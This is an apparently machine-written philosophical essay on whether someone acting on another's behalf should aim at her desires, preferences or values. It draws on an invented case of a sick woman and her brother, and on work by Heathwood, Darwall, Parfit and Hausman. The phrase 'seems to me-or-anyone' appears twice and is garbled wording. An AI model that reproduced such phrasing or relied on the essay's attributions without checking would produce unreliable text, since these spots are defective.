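# Values, Desires or Preferences: What to Aim at When Acting on Someone's Behalf

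## What it means to act on someone's behalf

Acting on someone's behalf means deciding or doing something for another person, in their interest or in their name. Parents do it for small children, relatives do it for patients who can no longer decide, and friends, guardians, lawyers and financial advisers routinely do it in less dramatic ways. All of them need some idea of what would count as acting well for the person concerned. Many philosophers look for the answer in that person's own desires, preferences or values. Which of these a helper goes by often makes no difference, but sometimes it matters a great deal.

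In an invented case, Rosa is ill for three months and gives her brother her bank card and diary, leaving him to manage her money and time. Most days she can talk for a while, but on bad days she cannot follow a question. She craves cigarettes. Her lease is running out, and she prefers the cheaper of the two flats on offer. She also values being an attentive mother to her eight-year-old daughter. The cheaper flat is an hour by bus from her daughter's school, while the more expensive one is round the corner from it.

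If the brother goes by Rosa's craving, he buys cigarettes and spends her one good hour of the afternoon taking her down to the courtyard to smoke. If he goes by her ranking of the flats, he rents the cheap one and saves the difference. If he goes by what she values, he rents the expensive one, keeps the good hour for her daughter, and covers part of the extra rent by not buying cigarettes. He cannot do all of this, and asking Rosa doesn't fully settle the choice, because she would sincerely say yes to a cigarette, the cheap flat and more time with her daughter.

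Her attitudes differ in kind as well as in what they are about. Wanting a cigarette is a plain desire, a state of wanting something to be so. Her view of the flats is a preference, which ranks one option above another. Valuing is more complex, and Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, describes it as a coordinated pattern of emotion and motivation towards something one takes to be relevant to how one's life goes. Tiberius's example is a parent who plans time with her child, enjoys it, minds missing the ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she thinks about how she is doing overall.

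### Target, evidence and limit

Part of the brother's trouble is that "taking her wishes into account" is ambiguous. One of Rosa's attitudes might be his target, which his act must serve to succeed. It might be evidence of what would be good for her. Or it might limit what he may do to her or in her name, whatever his aim. One attitude can play several of these roles at once. People who agree about what Rosa wants can still argue because they have given it different roles without saying so.

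Suppose Rosa's craving for cigarettes matters because she is miserable without nicotine and misery is bad for her. The craving is then evidence, and a patch that relieves the misery does the job without a cigarette. If the craving were the target, the patch would look more like a way of avoiding the job. When the brother says "but she wants them" and a cousin answers "only because she feels awful", they probably think they are arguing about smoking, but they are arguing about whether the craving, which is evidence, is also a target.

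Suppose Rosa, on a good day and knowing all the facts, refuses the expensive flat. Perhaps her brother must not sign for it against her refusal. That would limit what he may do, but it wouldn't show that the cheap flat is better for her or that he should aim to get it. If he infers that it is better for her because he can't overrule her, he will also stop looking for reasons to offer her, even though he can respect her refusal and still bring up the school run again.

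The opposite mistake is to treat a target as only a limit. Suppose the brother never interferes with Rosa's relationship with her daughter. He doesn't cancel visits or say anything to undermine her, but he never arranges a visit either. He has done nothing wrong if her being an attentive mother is only a limit on his conduct, but if it is the target, he has done badly, because he needed to advance it.

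### What is good for a person

The evidence here is evidence of well-being, meaning what is good for a person, as opposed to what is morally good or good in general. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, calls this prudential value and describes it as the kind of value people seek for others when they try to benefit them. Tiberius remarks that a person can have plenty of it without being a saint or contributing anything to art or world peace.

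Subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for a person because of that person's own attitudes to them. For example, Pallies (2025) writes in *A Hedonic Subjectivism* that having a cat is good for him because he loves cats. Objectivists deny that a person's attitudes alone determine what is good for them. Some objectivists list goods, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure, that make any life better. Others, called perfectionists, hold that a life goes well when the person fulfils their human nature. Wall and Sobel (2025) point out in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* that rival ways of drawing the distinction classify the same theories differently.

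The dispute matters to a helper because it changes the role that attitudes play. A subjectivist brother who aims at Rosa's well-being is aiming to satisfy some attitude of hers, and he must still decide which one. An objectivist brother can treat the same attitudes as useful but fallible evidence of what is good for her. Tiberius sees a trade-off between the two approaches. The closer a theory stays to what people actually want, the harder it is to see why well-being is worth having, since someone might want only money and power. But as a theory moves away from those wants, it becomes harder to see why the person herself should care about her well-being.

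That second worry motivates a widely accepted test for theories of well-being, the resonance constraint. In *Facts and Values*, Railton (1986) wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what he would find compelling or attractive to some degree, "at least if he were rational or aware". He thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him in any such way. Many philosophers think Railton identified something important, but according to Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, they agree little on what it is.

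Hawkins argues for one reading through the case of Samia, a newspaper writer. Writing gives Samia no pleasure, leaves her drained and depressed, and seems to her to have no value beyond the pay. It is very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for her now. So Hawkins proposes that for something to be a basic good for a person at a given time, she must respond positively to it or have some continuing positive engagement with it, or, if she is unaware of it, she would have to have responded positively had she known. But Hawkins applies this only to goods that a person already has. Hawkins is much more permissive about goods that are merely possible, and allows that the best choice open to a person may be one that she does not recognise as good at all, especially if it would involve a big change.

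This leaves Rosa's brother free to arrange something that doesn't appeal to her beforehand, as long as there is good reason to think she will come to like it. But the constraint doesn't settle which of her attitudes he should act on, since cigarettes, the cheap flat and time with her daughter all appeal to her. The constraint would count against theories on which, say, chess is good for Rosa however much it bores her. Objectivists can accept this by holding that the goods on their list benefit only people who can come to like them.

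### Care and respect

A further question is whether a helper should aim at the person's well-being at all. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Stephen Darwall (2002) distinguishes caring for someone from respecting her, either of which can lead us to act on her behalf. When we care for her, we want what is good for her, for her sake, whereas when we respect her, we attend to what she herself holds good and would want from her own point of view.

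Darwall defines well-being in terms of care. What is good for Rosa is whatever it would be rational to want for her insofar as one cares for her. This looks circular, because caring for someone seems to be just wanting her good. He answers that care is a natural psychological state that we can pick out without defining it. We explain a person's wanting someone's good by saying that he cares about her, and never the other way round.

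He has two main reasons for refusing to equate a person's good with what she values or prefers. The first is self-sacrifice. If realising one's values were the same as benefiting, nobody could make herself worse off overall by pursuing her values, except through weakness of will, and people plainly do. The second is depression. A depressed man may prefer isolation and sleep to an evening with friends, concede that the evening would be better for him, and ask why that matters. Aiming at his preference would mean leaving him in bed, but a helper who cares about him tries to get him out, within whatever limits respect sets.

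The depression case seems to me-or-anyone strong against equating a person's good with her current preferences.

The argument from self-sacrifice is easier to resist, because a subjectivist can say that only attitudes about a person's own life matter to her well-being. The value Rosa places on motherhood would then matter to her well-being, but an environmentalist's hopes for the planet long after her death would not matter to hers.

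A helper moved by care aims at something different from one moved by respect. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, illustrates this with a toddler and an adult daughter. The toddler's refusal to eat broccoli matters to his parents only as evidence that eating it will be frustrating or painful for him. The daughter is middle-aged and back in her parents' house. Her parents consider her diet, and even how much making her own choices contributes to her well-being, and conclude that she will be better off if they nag her into eating her greens. Darwall says they are almost certainly wrong, but even if they were right, their reasoning would contain "one or two thoughts too many", because they treat her wishes as evidence about her well-being when those wishes should have stopped them from nagging her.

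Darwall uses the same distinction to explain why so many economists and utilitarians came to measure how well people are doing by how far they get what they prefer. He conjectures that they were drawn to this measure by the idea that people have a claim to decide, a kind of vote, in matters that concern them, rather than by a view about what benefits people. If he is right, many of these theorists have made the same mistake the brother made about the flats.

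His examples make respect look simpler than it is for most helpers. The parents can respect their daughter by dropping the subject. Rosa's brother can't, because somebody has to sign a lease, and she has asked him to do it. Once a person delegates a decision, deferring to her say requires the helper to act on it, not just keep out of the way. Edlich and Vandieken (2022), in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, distinguish two ways of doing this. In representation, the helper stands in for the person, as the brother does when he signs in Rosa's name. In normative support, he acts on her claims without replacing her, as he would by backing her up in an argument with the landlord. They separate both from acting for someone's sake, which is a matter of motive. Neither requires affection, so a paid agent who dislikes Rosa could represent her perfectly well.

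It is also not obvious what counts as her will. She might choose the cheap flat because she wrongly believes it is near the school. Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that respecting someone's will means respecting both her choices and her preferences, giving some priority to informed and coherent preferences. On that view, the brother should at least tell her that the flat isn't near the school before he treats her answer as an instruction.

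### The two standards in medicine and law

Doctors and courts face the same question when a patient cannot decide for herself, and they have two standard answers. Substituted judgment means deciding as the patient would have decided if she were able to. Best interests means deciding by what is best for her, which may or may not take her own outlook into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces substituted judgment to respect for autonomy and best interests to beneficence, which is roughly Darwall's division between respect and care. On the orthodox view it describes, a helper first follows any instructions the patient left, then tries substituted judgment, and turns to best interests only when the patient has never been competent or when too little is known about her wishes and values.

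In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires a decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision. But in a ruling discussed in *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests*, Mr Justice Baker held that the decision must rest on the patient's best interests, not on what she would have decided. What she would have decided is therefore one consideration in determining her best interests, whereas under substituted judgment it is the decision that the decision-maker aims to reach.

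It is unclear how much this changes in practice. In a later English case, Lady Hale told decision-makers to put themselves in the individual patient's place and ask what his attitude to the treatment would be. *Can ‘Best Interests’ derail the trolley?* calls the opposition between the two standards a false dichotomy. The Stanford entry argues that they will often converge because, on any reasonable theory of well-being, much of what is good for a person is attaining what she values. They can still differ when someone who has never been competent values a thing that would wreck everything else she values, since a helper who goes by her best interests will protect the rest. Sulmasy and Snyder, two writers on medical ethics, have proposed a mixture called substituted interests. As *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* describes it, the helper applies the patient's "authentic values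 and real interests", including her known preferences.

Rosa's brother can't work out from any of these formulas what to do on one of her bad days. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) summarises substituted judgment as resting on the patient's "prior preferences and values", as if the two always agreed. But Rosa preferred the cheap flat, while her values favour the one near the school. If her brother asks himself what she would have wanted, the true answers also include her desires, such as for a cigarette.

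## Aiming at what the person desires

The simplest option for Rosa's brother is to get her what she wants. That may also be the best thing he could do for her if the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being is true, which holds that people are well off to the extent that they get what they desire.

One of its main defenders, Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, builds the simplest version from three claims. Getting what you desire is good for you in itself, and failing to get it is bad for you in itself. How good or bad it is depends only on how strong the desire is. The well-being in a life, or in any part of one, is the total good from satisfied desires minus the total bad from frustrated ones. For example, if Rosa gets something on Tuesday that she wants with a strength of 5, and misses something she wants with a strength of 2, her well-being for Tuesday is +3.

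A desire counts toward the sum only if the person wants the thing for its own sake. Someone who wants to switch on a CD player just to hear a band gains from hearing the band, not from switching it on. The person must also still want the thing while she has it. A gadget that Rosa orders after a late-night advert but no longer wants when it arrives adds nothing to the sum.

On the standard form of the theory, a desire is satisfied if the desired thing happens, even if the person never hears of it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, thinks this makes too many desires count toward how well a person's life goes. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never learns of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. If it did, Rosa's brother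 could benefit her by secretly paying the medical bills of someone she once met on a train and hoped would recover.

One remedy is to count only desires about the person's own life. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, objects that this leaves out a fan's desire that her team win, and considers instead counting only what the person is aware of. That is awkward for helpers, because the brother could then spare Rosa a harm just by hiding it from her. There is no agreed solution. In 2005 Heathwood thought that this problem, unlike the ones he was answering, probably defeated the simple theory.

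### Why a helper might want this target

The theory still has a lot to offer someone in the brother's position, because he doesn't need a view about which things are worth wanting. The political philosopher John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose only wish is to count blades of grass. A helper with a list of worthy pursuits would try to get him to give it up. Heathwood agrees that the man's life lacks excellence, but denies that this makes him badly off, and points out that we would probably harm him by stopping him.

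Aiming at desires also covers people who have no considered values. A two-year-old has no view about how her life should go, but she wants her blanket, and a babysitter who finds it has done her some good. Heathwood makes a similar point about people who live in the moment, some people with mental disabilities, and animals. Things can go well or badly for them even if they never reflect on what they want.

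The theory also fits the resonance constraint easily, since a person can hardly be indifferent to what she wants. It can even explain why friendship and knowledge look like goods for everyone. Nearly everyone wants them, and it is less obvious that they are good for someone who truly doesn't.

### Desires that do harm

People want things that are bad for them, and many philosophers have taken this to refute the theory. The usual response is to count only informed desires. Heathwood thinks the theory doesn't need that change. He imagines being thirsty beside a river and wanting to drink, not knowing that the water is polluted. Drinking would make him ill, so getting what he wants would be bad for him.

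His reply is that satisfying a desire can be good in itself but have bad consequences. He asks us to compare two short stretches of life, one in which the man drinks and one in which he stays thirsty, both ending before any illness could begin. The stretch with the drink seems better. Drinking is a mistake because, over the next few days, the man will want to eat, sleep and go out, and won't be able to. If the thirst had a strength of 6 and the illness frustrates desires adding up to 20, drinking leaves him with a net loss of 14, before we count the thirst he would otherwise have had to bear. He treats fear of the dentist in the same way. Skipping the appointment satisfies a real desire but leads to toothache later, so a man who was going to die that afternoon anyway would do better to skip it.

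This seems right to me-or-anyone who has ever regretted a second helping, and it gives the helper a clear job.

Rosa's brother has to consider which of her later desires an act will frustrate. If he refuses her a cigarette on these grounds, he is weighing her desire for it against others she will have later, not overriding her desires.

### Creating a craving in order to satisfy it

Looking ahead doesn't help with one of Parfit's cases, because nothing bad follows. In it, someone accepts the theory, and Parfit tells her that he is about to improve her life by injecting her with an addictive drug. Every morning she will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, though it would become very painful if she had to wait more than an hour. She never has to, because he gives her ample supplies. The injection and its after-effects are also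 neither pleasant nor painful, and she spends the rest of each day as she does now.

Most people would turn this down and would be sorry afterwards if he went ahead, though they might not be very sorry. They would dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and they would have to remember to carry the drug around.

Suppose the morning craving has a strength of 8, and the desire not to be an addict has a strength of 3. If he leaves her alone, she satisfies the second desire each day and scores +3. If he injects her, she scores +8 for the craving and −3 for the regret, a total of +5. She therefore gains 2 a day, or 730 a year. On these assumptions, the addiction benefits her whenever the craving is more than twice as strong as the regret, so a helper could make sure of benefiting her by using a drug that causes a strong enough craving.

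Ignoring desires that the person would rather not have doesn't repair the theory, as Parfit shows. Someone in great pain has an intense desire not to be in that state, and would also rather not have that desire. If we ignored it, we would have to conclude that great pain can't be bad for her. Parfit prefers to count only global desires, meaning desires about a person's whole life or a large part of it considered as a whole. The addict wants a life without the addiction, so on this view that life is better for her. But Heathwood asks what the view implies for people who have no global desires or can't form them. The two-year-old with the blanket is presumably one of them, so counting only global desires gives up one of the theory's best features.

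Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, compares the addict with a man in an example by the philosopher Warren Quinn. The man is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He isn't hoping for music, company or anything else. Quinn could not see how this gave the man any reason to turn radios on, even when he had nothing to lose by it. Quinn was arguing about reasons for action, but his point also applies to well-being, because if turning on a radio benefited the man, he would have some reason to do it. A helper would therefore not benefit him by switching radios off so that he could turn them on again.

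While the radio man is a problem for the claim that every desire counts, Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, objects to how the theory weighs desires. In his example, a diner waiting for ketchup has an unusually intense desire for the waiter to come back, mostly out of annoyance. The diner does want the ketchup and may well be pleased to get it. But the theory implies that its arrival is very good for him simply because he wants it so much, while at any given moment he may feel only a faint desire to pursue his long-term goals. Raibley says the same of enraged drivers who want revenge on other drivers, and of compulsive shoppers. He grants that the theory can count the revenge and the shopping as harmful overall, but he finds it strange to say that they do the person a great deal of good while they last.

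A defender could reply that a desire to be a good parent lasts for years, while the ketchup craving lasts five minutes. This reply helps only somewhat. In Heathwood's version, as Raibley describes it, a desire counts only while it is active in the person's mind, and Rosa isn't thinking about motherhood for most of the day.

### Wanting something and finding it appealing

Heathwood responds to the cases of the addict and the radio man by distinguishing two senses of "want". In the first, behavioural desire, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. She therefore wants to do anything she does voluntarily, and how much she wants it depends on which things she would choose over others. In the second, attraction desire, she wants something only if it appeals to her and she feels some enthusiasm for it, and the desire is as strong as the appeal. Heathwood argues that only attraction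 desires bear on well-being.

Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling longs to go for a walk, but a note arrives from a friend in a deep depression, and he goes to sit with the friend instead. He chose the visit freely, so in the behavioural sense he wanted it more than the walk. Yet he could truthfully say that he didn't want to go at all. Both descriptions make sense, and Heathwood takes this as evidence that "want" has two meanings.

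Lin (2016), in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, defends a similar restriction, that a desire matters to well-being if and only if something about its object attracts the person. He criticises Donald Bruckner's rival view, which requires that the person could describe the object in a way that makes the attraction comprehensible. The difference matters in practice to someone helping a small child, who may be unable to explain what is so good about a particular blanket. On Lin's view, her desire for it can count without an explanation.

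Heathwood tests the distinction on four cases. In one, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you're full, and your friend eats it. You crave the slice all evening, but you would still make the same choice. Judging by your choices, you most wanted your friend to have it, so the behavioural form of the theory implies that you acted in your own best interest. That looks wrong, because you made a small sacrifice. Darwall's argument from self-sacrifice rests on cases like this one. Heathwood replies that you lost out because eating the slice appealed to you and giving it up did not.

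He doesn't exclude desires just because they concern other people or come from a person's ideals. If you would have loved watching your friend eat the slice, and would have felt ashamed of taking it, giving it away may have been best for you. So the brother can count Rosa's wish to see her daughter happy, if the prospect appeals to her and she doesn't just accept it as a duty.

The restriction deals with compulsions directly. The radio man feels no enthusiasm for radios, so turning them on does him no good. Heathwood reads Parfit's addict the same way. She is driven to take the drug each morning, but nothing about it appeals to her. The 8 drops out of the sum, leaving only whatever regret she feels. He connects this with the psychologist Kent Berridge's argument that "wanting" can operate without "liking" and that this helps explain addiction.

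The third case is a smoker who gives up for a month. He has intense cravings almost constantly, but he holds out because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. At every moment he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke. If satisfying desires of that kind were what made his life go well, he would have had a good month, but he would tell you it was awful. Heathwood adds that the man dies at the end of the month from an unrelated aneurysm, so he never benefits from quitting. It seems clear that he would have been better off smoking. The attraction theory gets this right, because cigarettes appealed to him all month and abstaining didn't. If he had lived, the month could still have been worth it, given how many of his desires cancer would have frustrated.

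The last case comes from Fred Feldman. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She agrees, and so forms a desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur, which is satisfied. In the behavioural sense, this desire is extremely strong, because she would give up almost anything else that day to avoid being eaten. The behavioural version therefore implies that the remark made her day far better than an otherwise identical day on which the thought never occurred to her, and that a helper could do Rosa the same good by reading her a list of unlikely disasters. But Lois knows that dinosaurs are extinct and can't feel strongly about it. Heathwood concludes that satisfying the desire adds nothing to her well-being, although it would matter a great deal if she thought the danger was real.

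Together, the cases make a good argument for the restriction, because it deals with four problems that otherwise seem to need separate solutions. The restriction may also replace the rule that a desire counts only if its object is wanted for its own sake. Heathwood came to doubt that rule because of the example of a father who longs to see top marks on his son's report card. The father may want the marks only as a means to something else, but it still seems good for him when they arrive.

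The restriction makes helping harder. A person's choices show what they want in the behavioural sense, but attraction is harder to observe. Heathwood fairly replies that being easy to measure doesn't make a theory true. The brother still has to find out what appeals to Rosa, and he can't tell just from her saying yes to something.

### Cravings that do appeal

Raibley describes the addict's morning desires as warm, with a felt pull towards the drug. If he is right, they are attraction desires, and the 8 goes back into the sum. But his reading is hard to reconcile with Parfit's description, in which the injection isn't pleasant. Heathwood believes, though he doesn't rest his argument on it, that someone who finds a thing appealing while believing that she has it thereby takes pleasure in it. So if the injection still appealed to the addict while she was having it, it would be pleasant. If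 it stopped appealing to her as the needle went in, she would no longer want it when she got it, and by the rule in Heathwood's 2005 paper it wouldn't count. Either way, the case as Parfit wrote it isn't a problem for Heathwood's view.

The difficulty returns if the drug does appeal to her every morning, she goes on liking how it makes her feel, and it has no bad effects, but she still wishes she weren't hooked. Heathwood accepts that she is better off for the addiction. He thinks the word "addiction" prejudices us, because real addictions damage people's work, relationships or health, and this one doesn't. In his view, giving her the drug is more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby that she comes to love.

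He can account for more realistic cases of drug-taking. In a footnote he describes a recovering heroin addict who relapses, partly because even tying the tourniquet has come to appeal to her, but gets no high. The ritual does her a little good, but she is disappointed by the drug and dismayed at having given in, so the episode is probably bad for her overall.

The comparison with a hobby accounts for the pleasure but not the regret, since people who take up baking don't usually wish that they didn't bake. Heathwood can count the regret if the addict feels it as a real aversion, but only at its own strength, so an attraction of 8 still outweighs an aversion of 3. The drug's pleasantness won't persuade anyone who thinks that her settled objection to being addicted deserves more weight than that. The ketchup example raises the same issue. Restricting the theory to attraction desires changes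 which desires count, but strength of feeling still determines how much they count, which is what Raibley objected to.

In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood imagines that you have a fine life, with its share of unfulfilled desires. A billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that doesn't interest you. You would never see your family again, but he would also give you a pill that gradually made you want all of this and stop missing your old life. If the pill worked well enough, the new life would contain more satisfaction. The restriction to attraction desires wouldn't exclude the desires satisfied in that life, because they would be attraction desires.

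A defender of the theory can say that the move would be good for you, but that it would be wrong for the billionaire to make it without your consent. That answer treats consent as a limit on what he may do, which is plausible when he acts behind your back. It helps less when you ask a trusted friend whether to accept, because a friend who held the theory would have to tell you that the new life would be better for you. A helper who was supposed to defer to the person's desires would then be choosing them for her.

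### What this would mean for Rosa

If Rosa's brother accepts the refined theory, he will pay less attention to what she agrees to and more to what visibly pleases her. She ranks the cheaper flat first and would sign for it, but perhaps only the money she would save appeals to her. In that case her ranking doesn't count by itself, and he should compare what she would enjoy doing with the money with what she would enjoy about living round the corner from the school.

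He needs to know what appeals to Rosa about the cigarettes. Heathwood notes that people almost always want a drug for the way they expect it to make them feel. If that is true of Rosa, the nicotine patch gives her what she wants, unless she has also come to love smoking itself.

Suppose Rosa's craving for a cigarette has a strength of 8, her longing to see her daughter has a strength of 6, and she has one good hour. Taking her to the courtyard to smoke scores 8 − 6 = +2, and bringing her daughter scores 6 − 8 = −2, so if only that afternoon counted, he should take her to smoke. But if a patch cuts the craving to 2, the visit scores 6 − 2 = +4 and the cigarette scores 2 − 6 = −4, so he would put the patch on her in the morning and bring her daughter. He would also have to think beyond that afternoon, about Rosa's health and how much she will later want a close relationship with her daughter.

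On a bad day, Rosa may feel no desire to see her daughter and want only to smoke. Her usual longing then doesn't count towards that day's sum, and he has reason to bring the girl only if Rosa will be glad when she arrives or glad afterwards that she came. And if he could get Rosa to love a long television serial more than she had ever loved the visits, so that she permanently stopped missing her daughter, the refined theory would give him no reason to arrange the visits instead for Rosa's own good.

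## Aiming at what the person prefers

Rosa's brother can't easily observe what appeals to her, but he knows how she ranks the flats because she has told him. That makes preferences a convenient target. They are also convenient for economists, who can often infer them from what people buy.

A preference is always for one thing over another. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo points out that a person can want something when it is the only thing there is, but can prefer it only to an alternative, even if that alternative is nothing. People can also want two things without ranking them. In his example, someone wants a cold glass of water and also wants to catch a flight later. The traveller forms a preference between them only after learning that fetching the water means missing the flight.

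A person can also prefer one of two things she doesn't want. Suppose Rosa dislikes both flats and would much rather stay where she is, but still prefers the cheap one to the other. If her brother rents it, he satisfies her preference without getting her anything she wants. He also can't learn from her ranking how much she would mind the other flat, or whether both are so bad that he should look for a third.

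"Prefer" is ambiguous too. In Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Jill drinks water with dinner because she has promised her husband to stay sober. We can say that she preferred wine but drank water, or that, given her promise, she preferred water. Hausman thinks economists need the second way of speaking, because they use preferences to explain choices, and a ranking can only do that if it reflects everything the person thinks relevant. Fanciullo traces the ambiguity to the two senses of desire. One kind of preference depends only on what attracts or repels Jill, while the other depends on everything that moves her to act, including her promise. A friend who knows about the promise will rightly pour her water, but that doesn't make water the better drink for her.

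### What she chose, what she said and what she would say if she knew more

A person's revealed preferences are those her behaviour suggests, and her stated preferences are those she reports. Her informed preferences are those she would have with better information and reasoning.

Rosa's brother can go through her bank statements to see which preferences her behaviour reveals. He can learn her stated preferences by asking her on a good day or recalling what she said before she fell ill. He has no record of her informed preferences, so he has to start from what she says and work out what would change if she knew, for instance, that the cheap flat is an hour from the school.

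A person's values, desires and preferences can diverge. Suppose Rosa's bank statements show that she takes a taxi to her daughter's school whenever she is running late, although she says she can't afford to pay for convenience. Her behaviour suggests that being on time for her daughter matters more to her than the fare, but she may take taxis simply because she hates buses.

### Preferences as evidence

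Hausman denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) sets out his reasons. In his sense, a person's preferences reflect everything she cares about, so she can knowingly prefer what is worse for her. She can also prefer something because of a false belief or a psychological quirk. In all these cases, satisfying her preference may not make her better off.

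Hausman still thinks that preferences are often good evidence of well-being. When people rank their options, they usually care how each would affect them, and their beliefs about this are usually reasonable. Rosa knows better than her brother which breakfast she will enjoy. He thinks it makes sense to rely on preferences when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. The distortions he lists include overconfidence, inattention, inertia, short-sightedness, conformity, weakness of will and addiction.

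Rosa's preference for tea over coffee passes all three tests, so her brother can make tea. Her ranking of the flats may fail all three. She may put the cheap flat first partly to spare him worry, which isn't a self-interested reason. She may mistakenly think it is near the school. And after three months of illness, she may give more weight to next month's rent than to the next two years of trips to school. If so, her brother has reason to look into the flats himself, even though she has given him a clear answer.

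The tests are useful to a helper, but they don't show how good the evidence is when a preference passes them. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) objects that nobody has yet shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence we have. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, adds that Hausman's account supports no measure of well-being over another, so policymakers can't use it to choose when the measures disagree. Helpers can face the same problem. Suppose Rosa ranks the cheap flat first, but her diary shows that she is happiest on days when she walks her daughter to school. To decide which evidence to trust, her brother needs at least a rough idea of what well-being is, which Hausman's account was supposed to make unnecessary.

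### Looking for the true ranking

If the trouble with preferences is that people make mistakes, a helper could try to remove the mistakes. Many behavioural economists, who study how people actually choose, take this approach. Hausman, who supports a version of it, calls it purifying preferences. The helper tries to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control, and treats that as what she truly prefers.

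The plan addresses a real problem. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. In another experiment, Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive. Neither difference seems reasonable, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

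Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker apply a version of the plan to a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about gambles between different states of health, but his answers conflict with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The economists assume that the theory is the right standard and that the conflicts come from bias. They fit a model to the answers that allows for two biases, misweighing probabilities and minding losses more than equal gains. Then they remove the effects of these biases, and the doctor chooses by the preferences that remain.

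Correcting for a patient's bias can change which treatment the doctor chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient values full health at 100, life with a chronic condition at 80, and death at 0. An operation offers a 90 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death, while a drug would leave him with the condition for certain. He treats a 90 per cent chance as if it were 75 per cent, so he values the operation at 75 and would take the drug. Without the bias, he would value the operation at 90, so the doctor operates.

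The doctor has now taken a risk with the patient's life that the patient would have turned down. If the patient had misunderstood the odds, the doctor may have helped him. But if he understood them and dreaded a one-in-ten chance of dying, the correction has removed something he cared about. The survey answers alone can't show whether he misunderstood the odds.

Infante and colleagues make the deeper objection that the whole programme assumes a rational agent inside each of us, who has a complete and consistent ranking of the options but whose choices faulty psychology distorts. Nobody has explained how this agent reasons, or why its reasoning should produce such a ranking.

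They ask us to imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is just like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which he should choose. If they don't, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and he makes no error in reasoning by taking it. Insisting that a rational person must have a fixed ranking would only force him to make one up, and an invented ranking would not show what Joe prefers.

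One reply to this argument, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that we can make sense of purification without an inner agent if we think of rationality as structural, which roughly means that it depends on whether a person's attitudes fit together, not on how she reasons. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. The structural reply may remove the inner agent, but it doesn't obviously help someone acting on another person's behalf, because there is often more than one way to make a set of attitudes fit together. For example, a student would be consistent if she valued the mug at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both.

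A helper can still correct plain mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who buys the same electricity at a higher price has made one. So has Rosa, if she wrongly thinks the cheap flat is near the school. But if she ranks the cheap flat first whenever her helper mentions the rent first, and the other flat first whenever he mentions the school first, there may be no fact about which she really prefers. He can still choose for her, but he shouldn't think he has uncovered her true preference.

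### Fully informed selves

Some philosophers disagree with Hausman. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the view that well-being consists in satisfying informed preferences. The best-known accounts of this general kind, by Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, require much more than the removal of errors.

Brandt tests a person's desires by confronting them with all the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, and seeing which survive. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. Railton imagines a version of the person who is fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning, and asks what that version would want her actual self to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for herself. A fully informed Rosa would not need a street map, for example, but she would want the actual Rosa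 to have one.

In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) explains the appeal of such accounts with the example of a man who wants the drink in front of him because he thinks it is gin and tonic, when it is petrol and tonic. His desire is a poor guide to what he has reason to drink, because it responds to the drink as he imagines it. Sobel adds that the corrections must be procedural. They can make the person better informed or more coherent, but they can't be based on a prior view of what she ought to want. They must also help reveal what she really cares about. Counting only what she wants on Tuesdays while wearing a hat wouldn't favour any particular goods, but it would be arbitrary because it wouldn't help reveal this.

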